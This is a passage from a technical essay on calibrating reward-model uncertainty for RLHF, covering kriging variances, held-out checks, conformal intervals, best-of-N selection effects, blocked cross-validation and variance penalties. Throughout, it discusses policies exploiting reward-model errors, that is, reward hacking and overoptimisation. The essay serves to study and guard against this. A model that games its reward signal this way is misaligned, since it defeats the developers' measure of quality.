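Here T is the number of updates over which values stay related. Even an exact measurement from T updates ago has a correlation of only 0.37 with the present value and leaves 86% of the prior variance. More measurements of the same state from that time don't reduce the variance further. Geist and Pietquin's Kalman method has a similar effect for a value function with a fixed set of parameters. It lets the parameters take a small random step before each new observation.

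The number of updates is a rough measure of age, since a policy can change a lot in one update and hardly at all in the next hundred. The KL divergence accumulated between successive policies may be a better measure. To choose T using either one, a developer can run the agent again from the same set of states at several stages of training and plot the difference in average returns against the separation between stages. This plot is a variogram in time, and the developer can estimate T from it much as a geologist estimates a length scale from borehole data.

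## Checking the variances, on average and where an optimiser will go

The kernel, the noise model and the rule for discounting old data all rest on assumptions, so a developer needs to compare the variances they produce with actual errors. For ordinary responses, a developer can do this with held-out ratings. The variances need a separate test on the responses an optimiser selects, because those are the responses whose scores are most likely to be too high.

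### Three checks on held-out ratings

The developer sets aside some rated responses, fits the model to the rest and predicts the withheld ratings. Each rating contains noise, so the variance to test is V + σ², the variance of a new rating.

Interval coverage is the share of held-out ratings that fall inside their intervals. It should be close to 95% for intervals that extend 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. With 200 independent ratings, the share has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a result of 93% but not one of 85%.

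The mean squared standardised error compares the size of the errors with the stated variances:

(1/m) Σ (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))² / (V(xᵢ) + σ²)

Here m is the number of held-out ratings. The result should be near 1, with a standard error of about 0.10 for 200 independent Gaussian errors. A value of 4 means typical errors are twice as large as stated. If every variance is wrong by the same factor, multiplying them all by this result corrects them.

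Both checks are averages, and a variance can pass them without showing which predictions are bad. The remaining check is whether the stated variance correlates with the actual squared error. Suppose the correct variance is 0.1 for half of the responses and 1.9 for the other half, and rating noise is negligible. Three models with the same predictions but different variances would give:

| Stated variance | Coverage of 95% intervals | Mean squared standardised error | Correlation with squared error |
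|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for each response | 95% | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| 1.0 for every response | 92% | 1.0 | none |
| A quarter of the correct value | 67% | 4.0 | 0.43 |

The second-row model looks almost calibrated but is useless for choosing between responses, while the third-row model ranks them perfectly and needs only a constant multiplier to be calibrated.

Even the correct variance has a correlation of only 0.43 with the squared errors, because a single squared error is a very noisy measure of variance. With Gaussian errors, the correlation can't exceed 1/√3, or 0.58. A more informative check is to group the held-out responses by predicted variance and compare each group's mean squared error with its average predicted variance.

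Rating noise can hide a large mistake in V. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the model's V is 0.05 when it should be 0.20. The mean squared standardised error is then 1.20/1.05 = 1.14, which is hard to distinguish from 1 with 200 ratings, even though V is too small by a factor of four. If 20 people rate each test response and the developer averages their ratings, the noise variance falls to 0.05 and the mean squared standardised error rises to 0.25/0.10 = 2.5. A test set with few responses and many ratings for each can therefore reveal such errors better than one with many responses rated once.

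### What a wrong kernel does to coverage

A kernel can produce good predictions but bad variances. In *Asymptotic analysis of covariance parameter estimation for Gaussian processes in the misspecified case*, Bachoc (2018) simulated smooth functions on a line, each measured at 100 random points. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, but the model assumed 0.1, as might happen if an expert overlooked a source of measurement error. Bachoc estimated the length scale and prior variance by maximum likelihood and, separately, by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each measurement from all the others and picks the parameters with the smallest average squared error.

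Neighbouring measurements differed much more than the assumed noise allowed, so maximum likelihood fitted a length scale of about 1.1, when the true value was 3. Its mean squared prediction error was 0.255. Cross-validation gave a length scale of 3.5 and an error of 0.087, nearly as low as with the correct noise, but its intervals were much too narrow.

Multiplying the kernel and the noise variance by the same constant leaves every predicted mean unchanged, so cross-validation on squared errors can find the right ratio of noise to prior variance but not their overall size. The assumed noise variance was 0.16 times the true one, so the estimated prior variance and every kriging variance were also about 0.16 times their correct values. Standard deviations were therefore about 0.4 times their correct values, which implies that nominal 95% intervals contain the true value about 57% of the time.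 The mistake would show up in the mean squared standardised error, and multiplying the kriging variances by that error would largely correct them.

A kernel with the wrong smoothness is harder to repair. Rivera (2026), in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, fitted a squared exponential kernel, which assumes an extremely smooth function, to data from rougher ones. The true functions came from the Matérn family of kernels, which has a parameter for smoothness. Each dataset had 36, 49 or 100 noisy measurements on a square, and Rivera repeated each setting 1,000 times and checked the intervals at three unmeasured points. The table gives the range of coverage over all sample sizes, layouts and points:

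| True function | Standard kriging variance | With an allowance for estimated parameters | Rivera's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As smooth as assumed | 89–95% | 94–96% | 96–100% |
| Slightly rougher | 84–92% | 88–94% | 93–99% |
| Moderately rougher | 76–89% | 81–93% | 88–97% |
| Much rougher | 62–76% | 68–88% | 80–92% |

The allowance in the third column comes from a bootstrap, which simulates new datasets from the fitted model and measures how much the estimated parameters vary. It corrects the kind of shortfall that Muré found with estimated length scales, but it assumes the kernel family is correct. More data didn't help when that family was wrong. With 100 measurements, standard intervals for the roughest functions still had only 63–71% coverage. Rivera proves that as measurements accumulate in a fixed area, the uncertainty about parameters shrinks, but the error from a kernel of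 the wrong smoothness approaches a positive constant.

Rivera's correction compares the model's stated variances with its held-out errors. It splits the data into five parts, refits the model without each part in turn, and repeats this for 20 random splits. At each measured point it averages the squared held-out errors, subtracts a separate estimate of the noise, and divides by the average stated variance. A ratio of 2 means the stated variance is half what it should be. The method limits the ratios to between 0.5 and 4, then multiplies the kriging variance at a new point by the average of the ratios near it. It also widens the intervals if the standardised errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

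When the kernel is right, the correction makes the intervals too wide. At the centre of a regular grid of 100 measurements, the corrected intervals were 70% wider than the standard ones and contained the truth 99% of the time. Rivera attributes the excess mainly to the held-out predictions, which use only four-fifths of the data and so have larger errors than the final model. For the roughest functions, the correction was too small. At the central point with 100 measurements, the variance needed multiplying by about 4.3, more than the limit allows.

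Rivera designed the average over nearby points for two or three dimensions, so it would have to change for a reward model. A developer could instead compute one ratio for each type of response, such as proofs, stories and medical advice. But a type without ratings would have no ratio, and using another type's ratio assumes that the kernel is equally wrong for both.

### Why preferences need other measures

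None of these checks works directly on comparisons, where the developer can only test predicted probabilities. A held-out comparison shows which response won, so there is no numerical error to divide by a standard deviation, and nobody observes the true reward that an interval should contain.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the comparisons into bins by predicted probability and computes

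Σ (n_b / n) · |share of wins in bin b − average predicted probability in bin b|

where n_b of the n comparisons fall into bin b. If the model predicts 80% for a group of pairs and the favoured response wins 70% of the time, that bin has an error of 0.10.

A low calibration error is weak evidence that the model can separate noise in the labels from uncertainty due to a lack of relevant training data. A prediction of 50% can be perfectly calibrated both for pairs of equally good responses and for pairs unlike any in the training data. The difference would show only if many people judged each pair. Twenty annotators would split about evenly on two equally good responses, but on a pair unlike any in the training data they would often be close to unanimous, in a direction the model cannot predict.

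Single comparisons give some information about the variance when the predicted difference is far from zero. If the predicted difference is 2 with no uncertainty, the higher-scored response should win 88% of the time. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2, averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over that uncertainty gives 77%. A developer can therefore group pairs by both the predicted difference and its standard deviation, and check whether less certain groups have win rates closer to one half at the same predicted difference.

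### What RewardUQ measured

*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models so far. It tests four methods:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small networks | Disagreement among 20 two-layer networks | Only the small networks |
| LoRA ensemble | Disagreement among 8 low-rank adapters | Adapters throughout the language model |
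| Dropout | Disagreement among 20 copies with random features switched off | The language model itself |
| Bayesian linear head | Posterior variance of the final layer's weights | Only the final layer |

The dropout method infers a reward from how much more probable a response is under a fine-tuned language model than under the original, rather than from a separate reward model. Both ensembles include a penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero. Without it, two members could make the same prediction for every comparison but give rewards that differ by a constant, which the method would count as uncertainty.

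The team trained each method on three preference datasets, of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench, a standard benchmark covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The underlying language models were Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Some runs started from versions that another team had already tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The LoRA ensemble and dropout take more computation, so the team ran them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

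The framework puts an interval around each reward and calls a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. A useful uncertainty estimate should make many correct predictions confident and few wrong ones. With T correct and F wrong predictions, of which CT and CF are confident, the ranking score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right. If it is confident about all of them, its score is 0.40. If it is confident about only 500 of the correct predictions and 40 of the wrong ones, its score is 0.48, although its accuracy is the same.

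Another measure, the bound calibration error, turns the intervals into upper and lower limits on each preference probability and penalises limits that the observed frequencies violate. It penalises only intervals that are too narrow, so limits of 0 and 1 for every comparison would have zero error.

No method was consistently best. The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that freeze the language model did much better when it was already a reward model, but with a general-purpose model they did worse than the two methods that train it. Gains diminished as models grew, which the team attributes to overconfidence. The share of confident errors fell more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions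 rose.

Calibration differed less between methods. The expected calibration error was typically below 0.10 and the bound calibration error below 0.04, though the latter rose sharply for the ensemble of small networks on the largest general-purpose model. Part of this similarity comes from how the team chose settings. They first discarded those whose calibration errors on validation data exceeded fixed limits, then chose the one with the highest ranking score from the rest.

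Two choices make it hard to judge the size of the variances from these results. The intervals extend two standard deviations for dropout and the ensemble of small networks, but half a standard deviation for the Bayesian linear head, so the scores depend on the multiplier as well as the method. The overlap rule also ignores the covariance between the two rewards, so a comparison can be marked uncertain even when their order is almost certain.

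*RewardUQ* did not test any method inside reinforcement learning. The team left this out to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the many other things that affect a training run. The results support starting from a reward-tuned model, but they do not show which method would remain reliable when an optimiser is run against it.

### Intervals with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage without assuming that the kernel is right. A developer can apply it to kriging by setting aside, say, 99 rated responses and dividing the absolute error of each prediction by the model's standard deviation for that prediction. For 90% intervals, the developer takes the 90th smallest of these ratios. If that ratio is 2.5, intervals extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of the prediction will contain at least 90% of new ratings. A Gaussian model would use 1.64 standard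 deviations.

If the new response comes from the same source as the 99, its ratio is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them all, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Formally, the responses must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model on this principle. It predicts quantiles of the rating a response will receive, such as the values that the rating has a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of falling below, and uses the median as the reward. The interval is the narrowest range that spans enough neighbouring quantiles, and a held-out fifth of the training data determines how many are enough. When the quantiles are far apart, the interval is wide and the method treats the response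 as uncertain.

They tested the model on numerical ratings from three datasets. For each method, they kept the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty and measured the mean squared error on that half:

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best of the other methods | Conformal quantile model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
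| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

The new model had the smallest error on all three, but only by a small margin on the first two. A method can do well on this measure either because it ranks responses correctly by uncertainty or because its predictions are better to begin with. The experiments also don't test the coverage that the theory guarantees.

A quantile network's interval has to contain a noisy rating, so its width includes disagreement among raters, which more data would not remove. But training does not make the quantiles spread out where there are no data, so the interval can be narrow there, unlike one from kriging.

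The guarantee also holds only on average over all responses. In the first table of this section, stating a variance of 1.0 for every response gave 92% coverage overall, but only 84% for the harder half. Pan and colleagues prove that their intervals approach the right coverage for each individual response, but the proof assumes unlimited data, independent draws from one distribution and quantile estimates that converge to the true values.

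Policy optimisation breaks the assumption behind both guarantees, because the calibration responses come from the training data and the new ones come from a policy that has moved away from that data. Pan and colleagues report less reward hacking in their abstract, but all their experiments are offline. They acknowledge that the method still needs testing during reinforcement learning and that a severe shift may make its intervals unreliable. Rivera raises the same objection in geostatistics, where surveyors deliberately choose the measurement and prediction sites instead of drawing both from one distribution.

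Best-of-N breaks the exchangeability assumption even if the policy never changes. The N candidates may well be exchangeable with the calibration responses, but the selected one is not, because it is the one with the highest score.

### What selection does to a correct model

Suppose best-of-N chooses among 100 candidates whose true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1. Each raw score is the true reward plus independent noise of variance 1, so the scores have variance 2. The largest of 100 standard normal values averages 2.5, so the best score averages 2.5 × √2 = 3.5. Half of the variance in the scores is noise, so the true reward of the winning response averages half the best score, or 1.8.

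An interval of 1.96 noise standard deviations around the raw score contains the true reward for 95% of all candidates but for only about 60% of winners. Checking the intervals on random candidates would not reveal this lower coverage among winners.

Kriging corrects for this in advance. With prior variance 1 and noise variance 1, it multiplies each score by 1/(1 + 1), so it correctly predicts 1.8 for the average winner. Its intervals also have 95% coverage for winners, because the distribution of each candidate's true reward is already conditioned on the scores, and choosing a candidate by its score adds no further information. Krige made the same correction for panels of ore, and it doesn't depend on the number of candidates.

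But the correction depends on the prior variance. If the developer assumes a variance of 4 instead of 1, kriging multiplies the scores by 0.8 and predicts 2.8 for the average winner. That is 1.1 too high, more than the stated standard deviation of 0.9.

### A few bad errors among a thousand good ones

A model's uncertainty estimates can be right for almost every response and still be wrong for the ones it scores highest. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, again with true rewards of variance 1, and the model gives each prediction a standard deviation of 0.5. This is exactly right for 990 of them. The other ten contain something that the model overrates, such as a confident tone in a wrong answer, and their errors are centred on +3 instead of 0.

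The intervals for the ten candidates almost never contain the true reward, but this lowers overall coverage only from 95% to 94%. Yet one of the ten has the highest prediction more than 99% of the time. The highest prediction among the 990 sound candidates averages 2.8, and that candidate's true reward also averages 2.8. The highest prediction among the ten averages 4.3, but that candidate's true reward averages only 1.3, which is six stated standard deviations lower.

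| | Average prediction | Average true reward | Stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 990 sound candidates | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Best of the 10 overrated candidates | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Best-of-N would return the worse of these two responses almost every time. The mean squared standardised error shows the problem more clearly than coverage, because squaring emphasises large errors. It is 1.36 if the test ratings have no noise. With a noise variance of 1, it falls to 1.07, which is easy to overlook. Multiplying all the variances by 1.36 would not help, because the ten would still have the highest predictions and the same stated variance as everything else.

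The chance of finding such a response grows with the number of responses searched. If 1% of responses are overrated, a pool of ten contains at least one of them for about 10% of prompts, a pool of 100 for 63%, and a pool of 1,000 for practically all prompts. A model that is safe at one pool size can therefore fail at a larger one.

### Testing the responses an optimiser picks

The most direct test is to run the intended optimiser, have people rate its winning responses, and apply the same checks to those responses alone. The average signed error, predicted minus actual, matters most here because selection favours overestimates. A linear head applied to a reward that levels off would fail this test, even if it passed every check on the original data.

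This test takes few ratings. In the example with ten overrated candidates, a random sample of 200 responses would contain about two of them, while the winners for only 20 prompts would nearly all be overrated, with errors averaging 3 points. The developer can repeat the test at N = 10, 100 and 1,000, or at several values of the KL divergence for reinforcement learning, to find where the predictions begin to fail. If human ratings cost too much, the developer can use a larger gold reward model instead, as Gao and colleagues did, but the test will then miss any errors that the two models share.

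These ratings no longer work as a test once the developer has added them to the training data. The refitted model will probably have corrected the errors they exposed, and the next search will look for others. Each new round of optimisation therefore needs a few fresh ratings of its highest-scoring candidates.

### Blocked cross-validation

Before any optimisation, a developer can imitate the shift by making the held-out data less like the training data. A random split keeps the two similar. If a dataset contains a hundred similar proofs, a random 80/20 split leaves about eighty of them in training, so the test measures how well the model predicts a proof with eighty near neighbours.

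Geostatisticians and ecologists have the same difficulty with clustered measurements on a map. They use blocked cross-validation, which divides the map into blocks and holds out one block at a time, so the model must predict values at places some distance from the measurements it was fitted to. For a reward model, a block can be a whole type of response, such as all the proofs, all the poems or all the answers in one language.

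To see how much the two kinds of split can differ, suppose a dataset has many types of response, with 100 exact ratings of each. The true reward has variance 1, of which 0.9 is common to all responses of a type and 0.1 is specific to each response. Different types are unrelated, but a mistaken model assumes that 0.8 of the 0.9 is common to all types.

| What the developer holds out | Variance stated by the mistaken model | Actual error variance | Mean squared standardised error |
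|---|---|---|---|
| Single responses | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | 1 |
| Whole types | about 0.2 | about 1.0 | 5 |

When a single response is held out, the other 99 of the same type determine the shared part, so the mistaken assumption has no effect. It matters only for a new type, where the model gives too much weight to what it learned from the other types.

Blocking reduces the effective sample size. Responses of one type share most of their error, so eight held-out types provide roughly eight independent errors, however many responses each contains. The mean squared standardised error then has a standard error of about 0.5, so a value of 5 can be distinguished from the expected value of 1, but a value of 1.3 cannot.

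Holding out whole blocks can also be too severe a test. If the policy will stay close to the labelled responses, errors on entirely new types of response overstate the risk. Held-out responses should be about as far from the training data as the responses the model will have to score. Bachoc makes a related point about measurements on a regular grid, where leaving out one point creates a gap larger than any that the finished model has to fill, so the errors do not represent those at new points.

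Policy checkpoints, saved copies of the model from different stages of training, make more realistic blocks. A developer with labels from five checkpoints can fit the reward model on the first two and test it on the third, then fit it on the first three and test it on the fourth, and so on. If the mean squared standardised error rises from 1.1 to 1.8 to 3 over these tests, the variance is growing too slowly with distance from the training data. The tests are limited because each later checkpoint exploited the errors of the reward model it was trained against. A new reward model will have some different errors, which only a search against that model can find.

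In either version, the held-out block must stay out of every stage of fitting, including the choice of kernel parameters and any fine-tuning of the embedding. This is hard to ensure with a language model that someone else has tuned on millions of comparisons, because its features may already reflect judgements of the supposedly unseen type. A developer who follows *RewardUQ*'s results and starts from such a model should therefore expect it to do somewhat better on a blocked test than on a type that is really new.

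### The area of applicability

Blocked cross-validation gives an error estimate, but the developer still has to decide which new responses it applies to. Meyer and Pebesma addressed this problem for maps made with machine learning in *Predicting into unknown space?* (2021). Their models predict variables such as vegetation from climate and soil, so a place can be close to a measured site on the map but have a combination of conditions absent from the training data.

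They first put all the inputs on a common scale and weight them by their importance to the model. For a new point they then compute a dissimilarity index:

distance to the nearest training point / average distance between training points

To set a threshold for the index, they also compute it for each training point, using the distance to the nearest point in a different cross-validation fold. The threshold is the largest of these values after outliers are removed. New points at or below the threshold form the area of applicability, where the cross-validation error should hold on average.

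Suppose training responses are on average 10 units apart, and in cross-validation the distance to the nearest response in another fold is at most 4. The threshold is then 4/10, or 0.4. A new response 3 units from its nearest training response has an index of 0.3 and lies inside the area, while one 6 units away has an index of 0.6 and lies outside. The model may still be right about the second response, but cross-validation has not tested the model at that distance.

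The choice of folds therefore changes both the size of the area and the error expected inside it. Random folds give a low threshold and a small area with a small expected error. If each fold is a whole response type or a later checkpoint, the threshold is higher and more new responses fall inside the area, but their expected error is larger. A developer has to report the area and the error from the same folds.

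Unlike a kriging variance, the index needs neither a length scale nor a prior variance, so it is a partly independent check. A response with a small variance that lies outside the area is worth having a person judge, because the small variance depends on a kernel that nobody has tested at that distance.

With embeddings, weighting features by importance can hide those on which the model has the least data. A feature that never varied within the compared pairs may get a weight near zero, and the index would then ignore any change in it, however large. Equal weights are safer here. Distances in high dimensions can also be nearly equal. With 300,000 random points in the 1,000-dimensional cube, almost every new point would have an index of about 0.92. The developer should compute the index in a smaller subspace and confirm on held-out types that errors rise with it.

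Distance from the training data and disagreement between models can also move in opposite directions. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with three strengths of penalty for leaving its starting point, then optimised each version against an ensemble of three reward models. As the penalty rose, the average distance of the responses from the centre of the reward models' training data fell from 0.175 to 0.163, while the ensemble's disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09. The most heavily penalised policy looked safest by distance but riskiest by disagreement, and it had the largest cumulative gap between learned and true reward. But there were only three conditions, and any given ordering of three would occur by chance one time in six. Distance to the centre is also a cruder measure than distance to the nearest training response, since a response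 can be near the centre of the data and far from every example.

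## Using the variance to limit optimisation

When the variance roughly matches the actual errors, a developer choosing between responses can subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the predicted reward, subtract a multiple of the variance instead, reject responses whose variance exceeds a threshold, or send uncertain responses to a judge. Below, μ is a response's predicted reward and σ² is its predictive variance (V in the kriging formulas), not the noise variance of a rating.

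### Four rules for two responses

Suppose response A has a predicted reward of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and response B has a predicted reward of 2.6 with a standard deviation of 1.0.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Response returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward alone | 2.0 | 2.6 | B |
| Subtract one standard deviation | 1.8 | 1.6 | A |
| Subtract the variance | 1.96 | 1.60 | A |
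| Refuse standard deviations above 0.5 | 2.0 | refused | A |
| Have a judge rate B first | 2.0 | the rating | whichever is higher |

If the model is correct, B is a better choice than A. With independent errors, B's true reward is higher with probability 0.72, and by 0.6 on average. The kriging prediction already allows for high scores tending to be overestimates, so a further penalty for variance needs its own justification. One justification is that a very bad response may do more harm than a very good one does good. Another is that the model may leave out some errors, for example because its kernel is too smooth, and the developer expects those errors to be largest where the variance is large.

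Having B rated first gives the best result on average. If the rating is exact, the developer returns B when its rating is above 2.0 and A otherwise, which raises the expected reward from 2.6 to 2.77. The judge can be a human or a model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system by Xu and colleagues that passes uncertain cases to a stronger language model.

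A high enough predicted reward can outweigh a penalty, but not a threshold. With a penalty of one standard deviation, B would be selected again if its predicted reward were 3.0, and a search over thousands of responses tends to find responses with scores that high. With a threshold, the developer has to decide what to do when every candidate's uncertainty exceeds it. One option is to return an ordinary response from the reference policy.

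The two penalties also behave differently when comparisons don't determine the constant shared by all rewards. Uncertainty about this constant adds the same amount to every variance, so the gaps between variances stay the same while the gaps between standard deviations shrink. The variance penalty therefore ranks candidates the same way whether or not this uncertainty is included.

The variance penalty also grows faster than a standard deviation penalty on extreme responses. For the linear head that adds 0.8 ± 0.1 to the reward for each unit of detail, subtracting a moderate multiple of the standard deviation never stops the search for more detail. A variance penalty with coefficient λ gives c units of detail a score of 0.8c − 0.01λc², which peaks at c = 40/λ. With λ = 1, the search stops only at 40 times the range of the training data.

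### Deriving the size of the penalty

Hahami and colleagues derive a coefficient for the variance penalty from the KL charge that reinforcement learning already includes. They write the coefficient of that charge as β. Let p be the model's distribution for the reward of one response. Imagine an adversary who can replace p with any other distribution Q but has to pay β times the KL divergence between them. The response's score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

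score = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero shows that the worst Q is proportional to p(r)·exp(−r/β). It gives low rewards more weight than p does. Substituting it back gives

score = −β ln E_p[exp(−r/β)]

If p is Gaussian, the worst Q has the same variance and a mean of μ − σ²/β. The adversary pays β · σ²/(2β²), or σ²/(2β), for moving the mean that far. The total is

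μ − σ²/β + σ²/(2β) = μ − σ²/(2β)

For response B at β = 0.5, the adversary lowers the mean from 2.6 to 0.6 and pays 1.0, so the score is 1.60. Other values of β give:

| β | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 1.60 |
| 0.8 | 1.975 | 1.975 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 2.35 |

A ranks higher at β = 0.5 and B at β = 2. A small KL coefficient β lets the policy move far from the reference, so the formula applies a larger variance penalty. Since β is in units of reward, the variance coefficient also adjusts if the developer rescales the rewards.

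The minus sign comes from the decision to guard against the worst case. Hahami and colleagues also derive a score by treating exp(r/β) as the evidence in favour of a response and averaging it over p, as in Bayesian inference. This gives μ + σ²/(2β), so at β = 0.5 the scores are 2.04 for A and 3.60 for B. The same variance can therefore justify a bonus or a penalty. The penalty also equals aV/2, the correction for a loss that rises exponentially with overestimates, with a = 1/β.

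The derivation further assumes that the KL penalty and the adversary use the same β. Hahami and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and note that the adversary's coefficient could be cβ, where c sets the desired degree of pessimism. The developer then has to choose c, so the derivation does not remove the need for tuning. It also assumes that σ² is well calibrated. If the estimated variance is a quarter of the correct value, the variance penalty is a quarter of what it should be.

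For an ensemble of reward models, the general formula's score approaches the members' average reward as β grows and their lowest reward as β shrinks. Both limits are common rules for combining an ensemble's rewards. The Gaussian version can give too low a score when β is small. Suppose eight of ten members give a response a reward of 3 and two give it −1. The mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56, so at β = 0.25 the Gaussian formula gives −2.9, far below any member's reward, while the general formula gives −0.6.

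A small ensemble also estimates the variance poorly, with a relative error of about 71% for five members. Hahami and colleagues single out a Bayesian linear head as a natural fit because it has no such sampling error and its distribution is already Gaussian under the Laplace approximation. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it remains an open question whether 1/(2β) works better than a tuned coefficient.

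Best-of-N has no KL penalty, but a developer can estimate a roughly equivalent coefficient β. If rewards among ordinary responses are Gaussian with standard deviation s, optimising with a KL penalty of coefficient β produces a divergence of s²/(2β²). With s = 1, this equals the divergence of best-of-N when β is 0.60 for ten samples and 0.29 for a thousand. The corresponding coefficients on the variance penalty, 1/(2β), are 0.84 and 1.7, so a developer should penalise variance more heavily when searching through more candidates.

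### What Gaussian process bandits guarantee

Researchers have proved guarantees for lower and upper bounds of this kind in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks an option and observes only that option's noisy reward. The guarantees start from an interval that holds at every input at once:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ w σ(x)

If this interval is valid, a penalty of w standard deviations limits the loss from relying on the model. Let x* be the truly best candidate and x̂ the one with the highest lower bound. Then

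f(x̂) ≥ μ(x̂) − wσ(x̂) ≥ μ(x*) − wσ(x*) ≥ f(x*) − 2wσ(x*)

The loss is at most 2w times the standard deviation of the best candidate, however uncertain the others are. With w = 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is 0.8. If the developer instead chooses x̂ as the response with the highest prediction, the limit is wσ(x*) + wσ(x̂). This can be very large, because the search does not penalise responses with a large standard deviation.

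Srinivas, Krause and colleagues used the same interval in 2010 to analyse GP-UCB, an algorithm that favours uncertainty instead of penalising it. At each step it measures the input with the highest upper bound, μ + wσ. The value at that input falls short of the maximum by at most 2wσ, so a large shortfall is possible only where the variance is large, and the measurement reduces that variance. The squared standard deviations over T steps sum to at most a constant multiple of the information gain γ, so the average shortfall shrinks roughly as w√(γ/T). Choosing by the upper bound works for GP-UCB because, like other Bayesian optimisers, it measures every input it picks. A developer using best-of-N has more reason to choose by the lower bound, because best-of-N does not measure what it picks.

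The multiplier w depends on a quantity the developer has to know beforehand. One standard form is

w = C + √(2γ + 2 ln(1/δ))

The interval then holds at every input with probability at least 1 − δ. C is an upper limit on the true function's norm in the kernel's function space, which measures the function's complexity. For a linear head whose weights have prior variance 1, this norm is the length of the true weight vector. For other kernels, a function that takes the values **f** at a set of measured points has a norm of at least √(**f**ᵀK⁻¹**f**).

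With a squared exponential kernel of prior variance 1 and two exact measurements one length scale apart, the function's complexity is at least 1.03 if the measured values are 1.0 and 0.4. If they are 1.0 and −5, it is at least 7.1, and a developer who had assumed C = 2 would have no guarantee. A developer can learn from data that C is too small but never that it is large enough, because the function could have a sharp spike between the measured points. Any confident error an optimiser might find corresponds to such a spike.

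Even with a correct C, the intervals are wide. With C = 2, γ = 20 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier w is 8.8. For a linear head on 4,096 features, with embeddings of length 1 and 300,000 ratings of noise variance 1, γ can reach about 8,800 and w can exceed 130. Using a multiplier of 1 or 2 instead makes the penalty practical, but the guarantee no longer holds.

### Safe exploration by lower bounds

SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies the interval to experiments that can do damage, such as adjusting the electrical stimulation of a patient's spinal cord. The user sets a minimum acceptable value h and provides a few starting settings known to be safe. The algorithm then measures only settings that it can show to be above h. From a safe setting x with lower bound l(x), it can extend the safe set to x′ if

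l(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h

where L limits how fast the function can change. Among the safe settings, it measures the one with the widest interval, provided that setting could be the best or could help to extend the safe set. If C and L are correct, then with high probability the algorithm never measures a value below h, and it eventually comes close to the best value it can safely reach. It may miss a better region if every path there crosses unsafe settings.

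With h = 1.5 and w = 2, the rule accepts response A, whose lower bound is 1.6, and rejects response B, whose lower bound is 0.6. A chatbot developer can relax SafeOpt's restriction on measurements, because asking a rater to read a bad draft usually does little harm. The developer can collect ratings of B freely and apply the threshold only to responses that reach users. For an agent that acts in the world, measuring an action's value may mean carrying it out, in which case the restriction applies in full.

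### Ensembles and Laplace-LoRA

The experiments on language models use much smaller multipliers than the theory requires. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of five proxy reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied preference labels for 46,000 prompts, and in some experiments the team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies in the main tests had 44 million. The team compared three ways to combine the five rewards, which were taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

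For best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples, neither the lowest reward nor the variance penalty led to overoptimisation, but the average did when the labels were noisy. All three rules improved the final gold score over single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Much of the gain therefore comes from averaging, and the variance penalty matters most when the labels are noisy. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, using the lowest reward or the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it.

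An ensemble's disagreement misses any error that all its members share. Yang and colleagues note that Eisenstein and colleagues found that optimisation can exploit all the members of an ensemble at once. Suppose each member's error has variance 1, of which 0.8 is common to all members because they learned from the same data. Their disagreement then has a variance of only 0.2, so the ensemble gives a standard deviation of 0.45 when the correct one is close to 1. A kriging variance can be large wherever data are missing, because it does not depend on disagreement between members. But it is still affected by errors in the features and kernel it uses.

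Yang and colleagues tested the Laplace approximation for LoRA-tuned reward models in nearly the same setting, with a 70-million-parameter proxy and 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. To estimate best-of-n results for every smaller n from the same responses, they ranked each prompt's responses by proxy score. The i-th lowest of M responses has the highest proxy score in a random subset of size n with probability (i−1 choose n−1)/(M choose n). The expected gold score is the average of the responses' gold scores, weighted by these probabilities.

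The gold score for the ordinary reward model fell at large N, and subtracting either the standard deviation or the variance substantially reduced this fall. The two penalties performed about equally well, though the variance was perhaps slightly better at small N. An ensemble of ordinary models did much better than a single one, and adding a Laplace variance to each member improved it further. The paper's conclusion also mentions a gain in reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-N.

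### One worst case for the whole reward function

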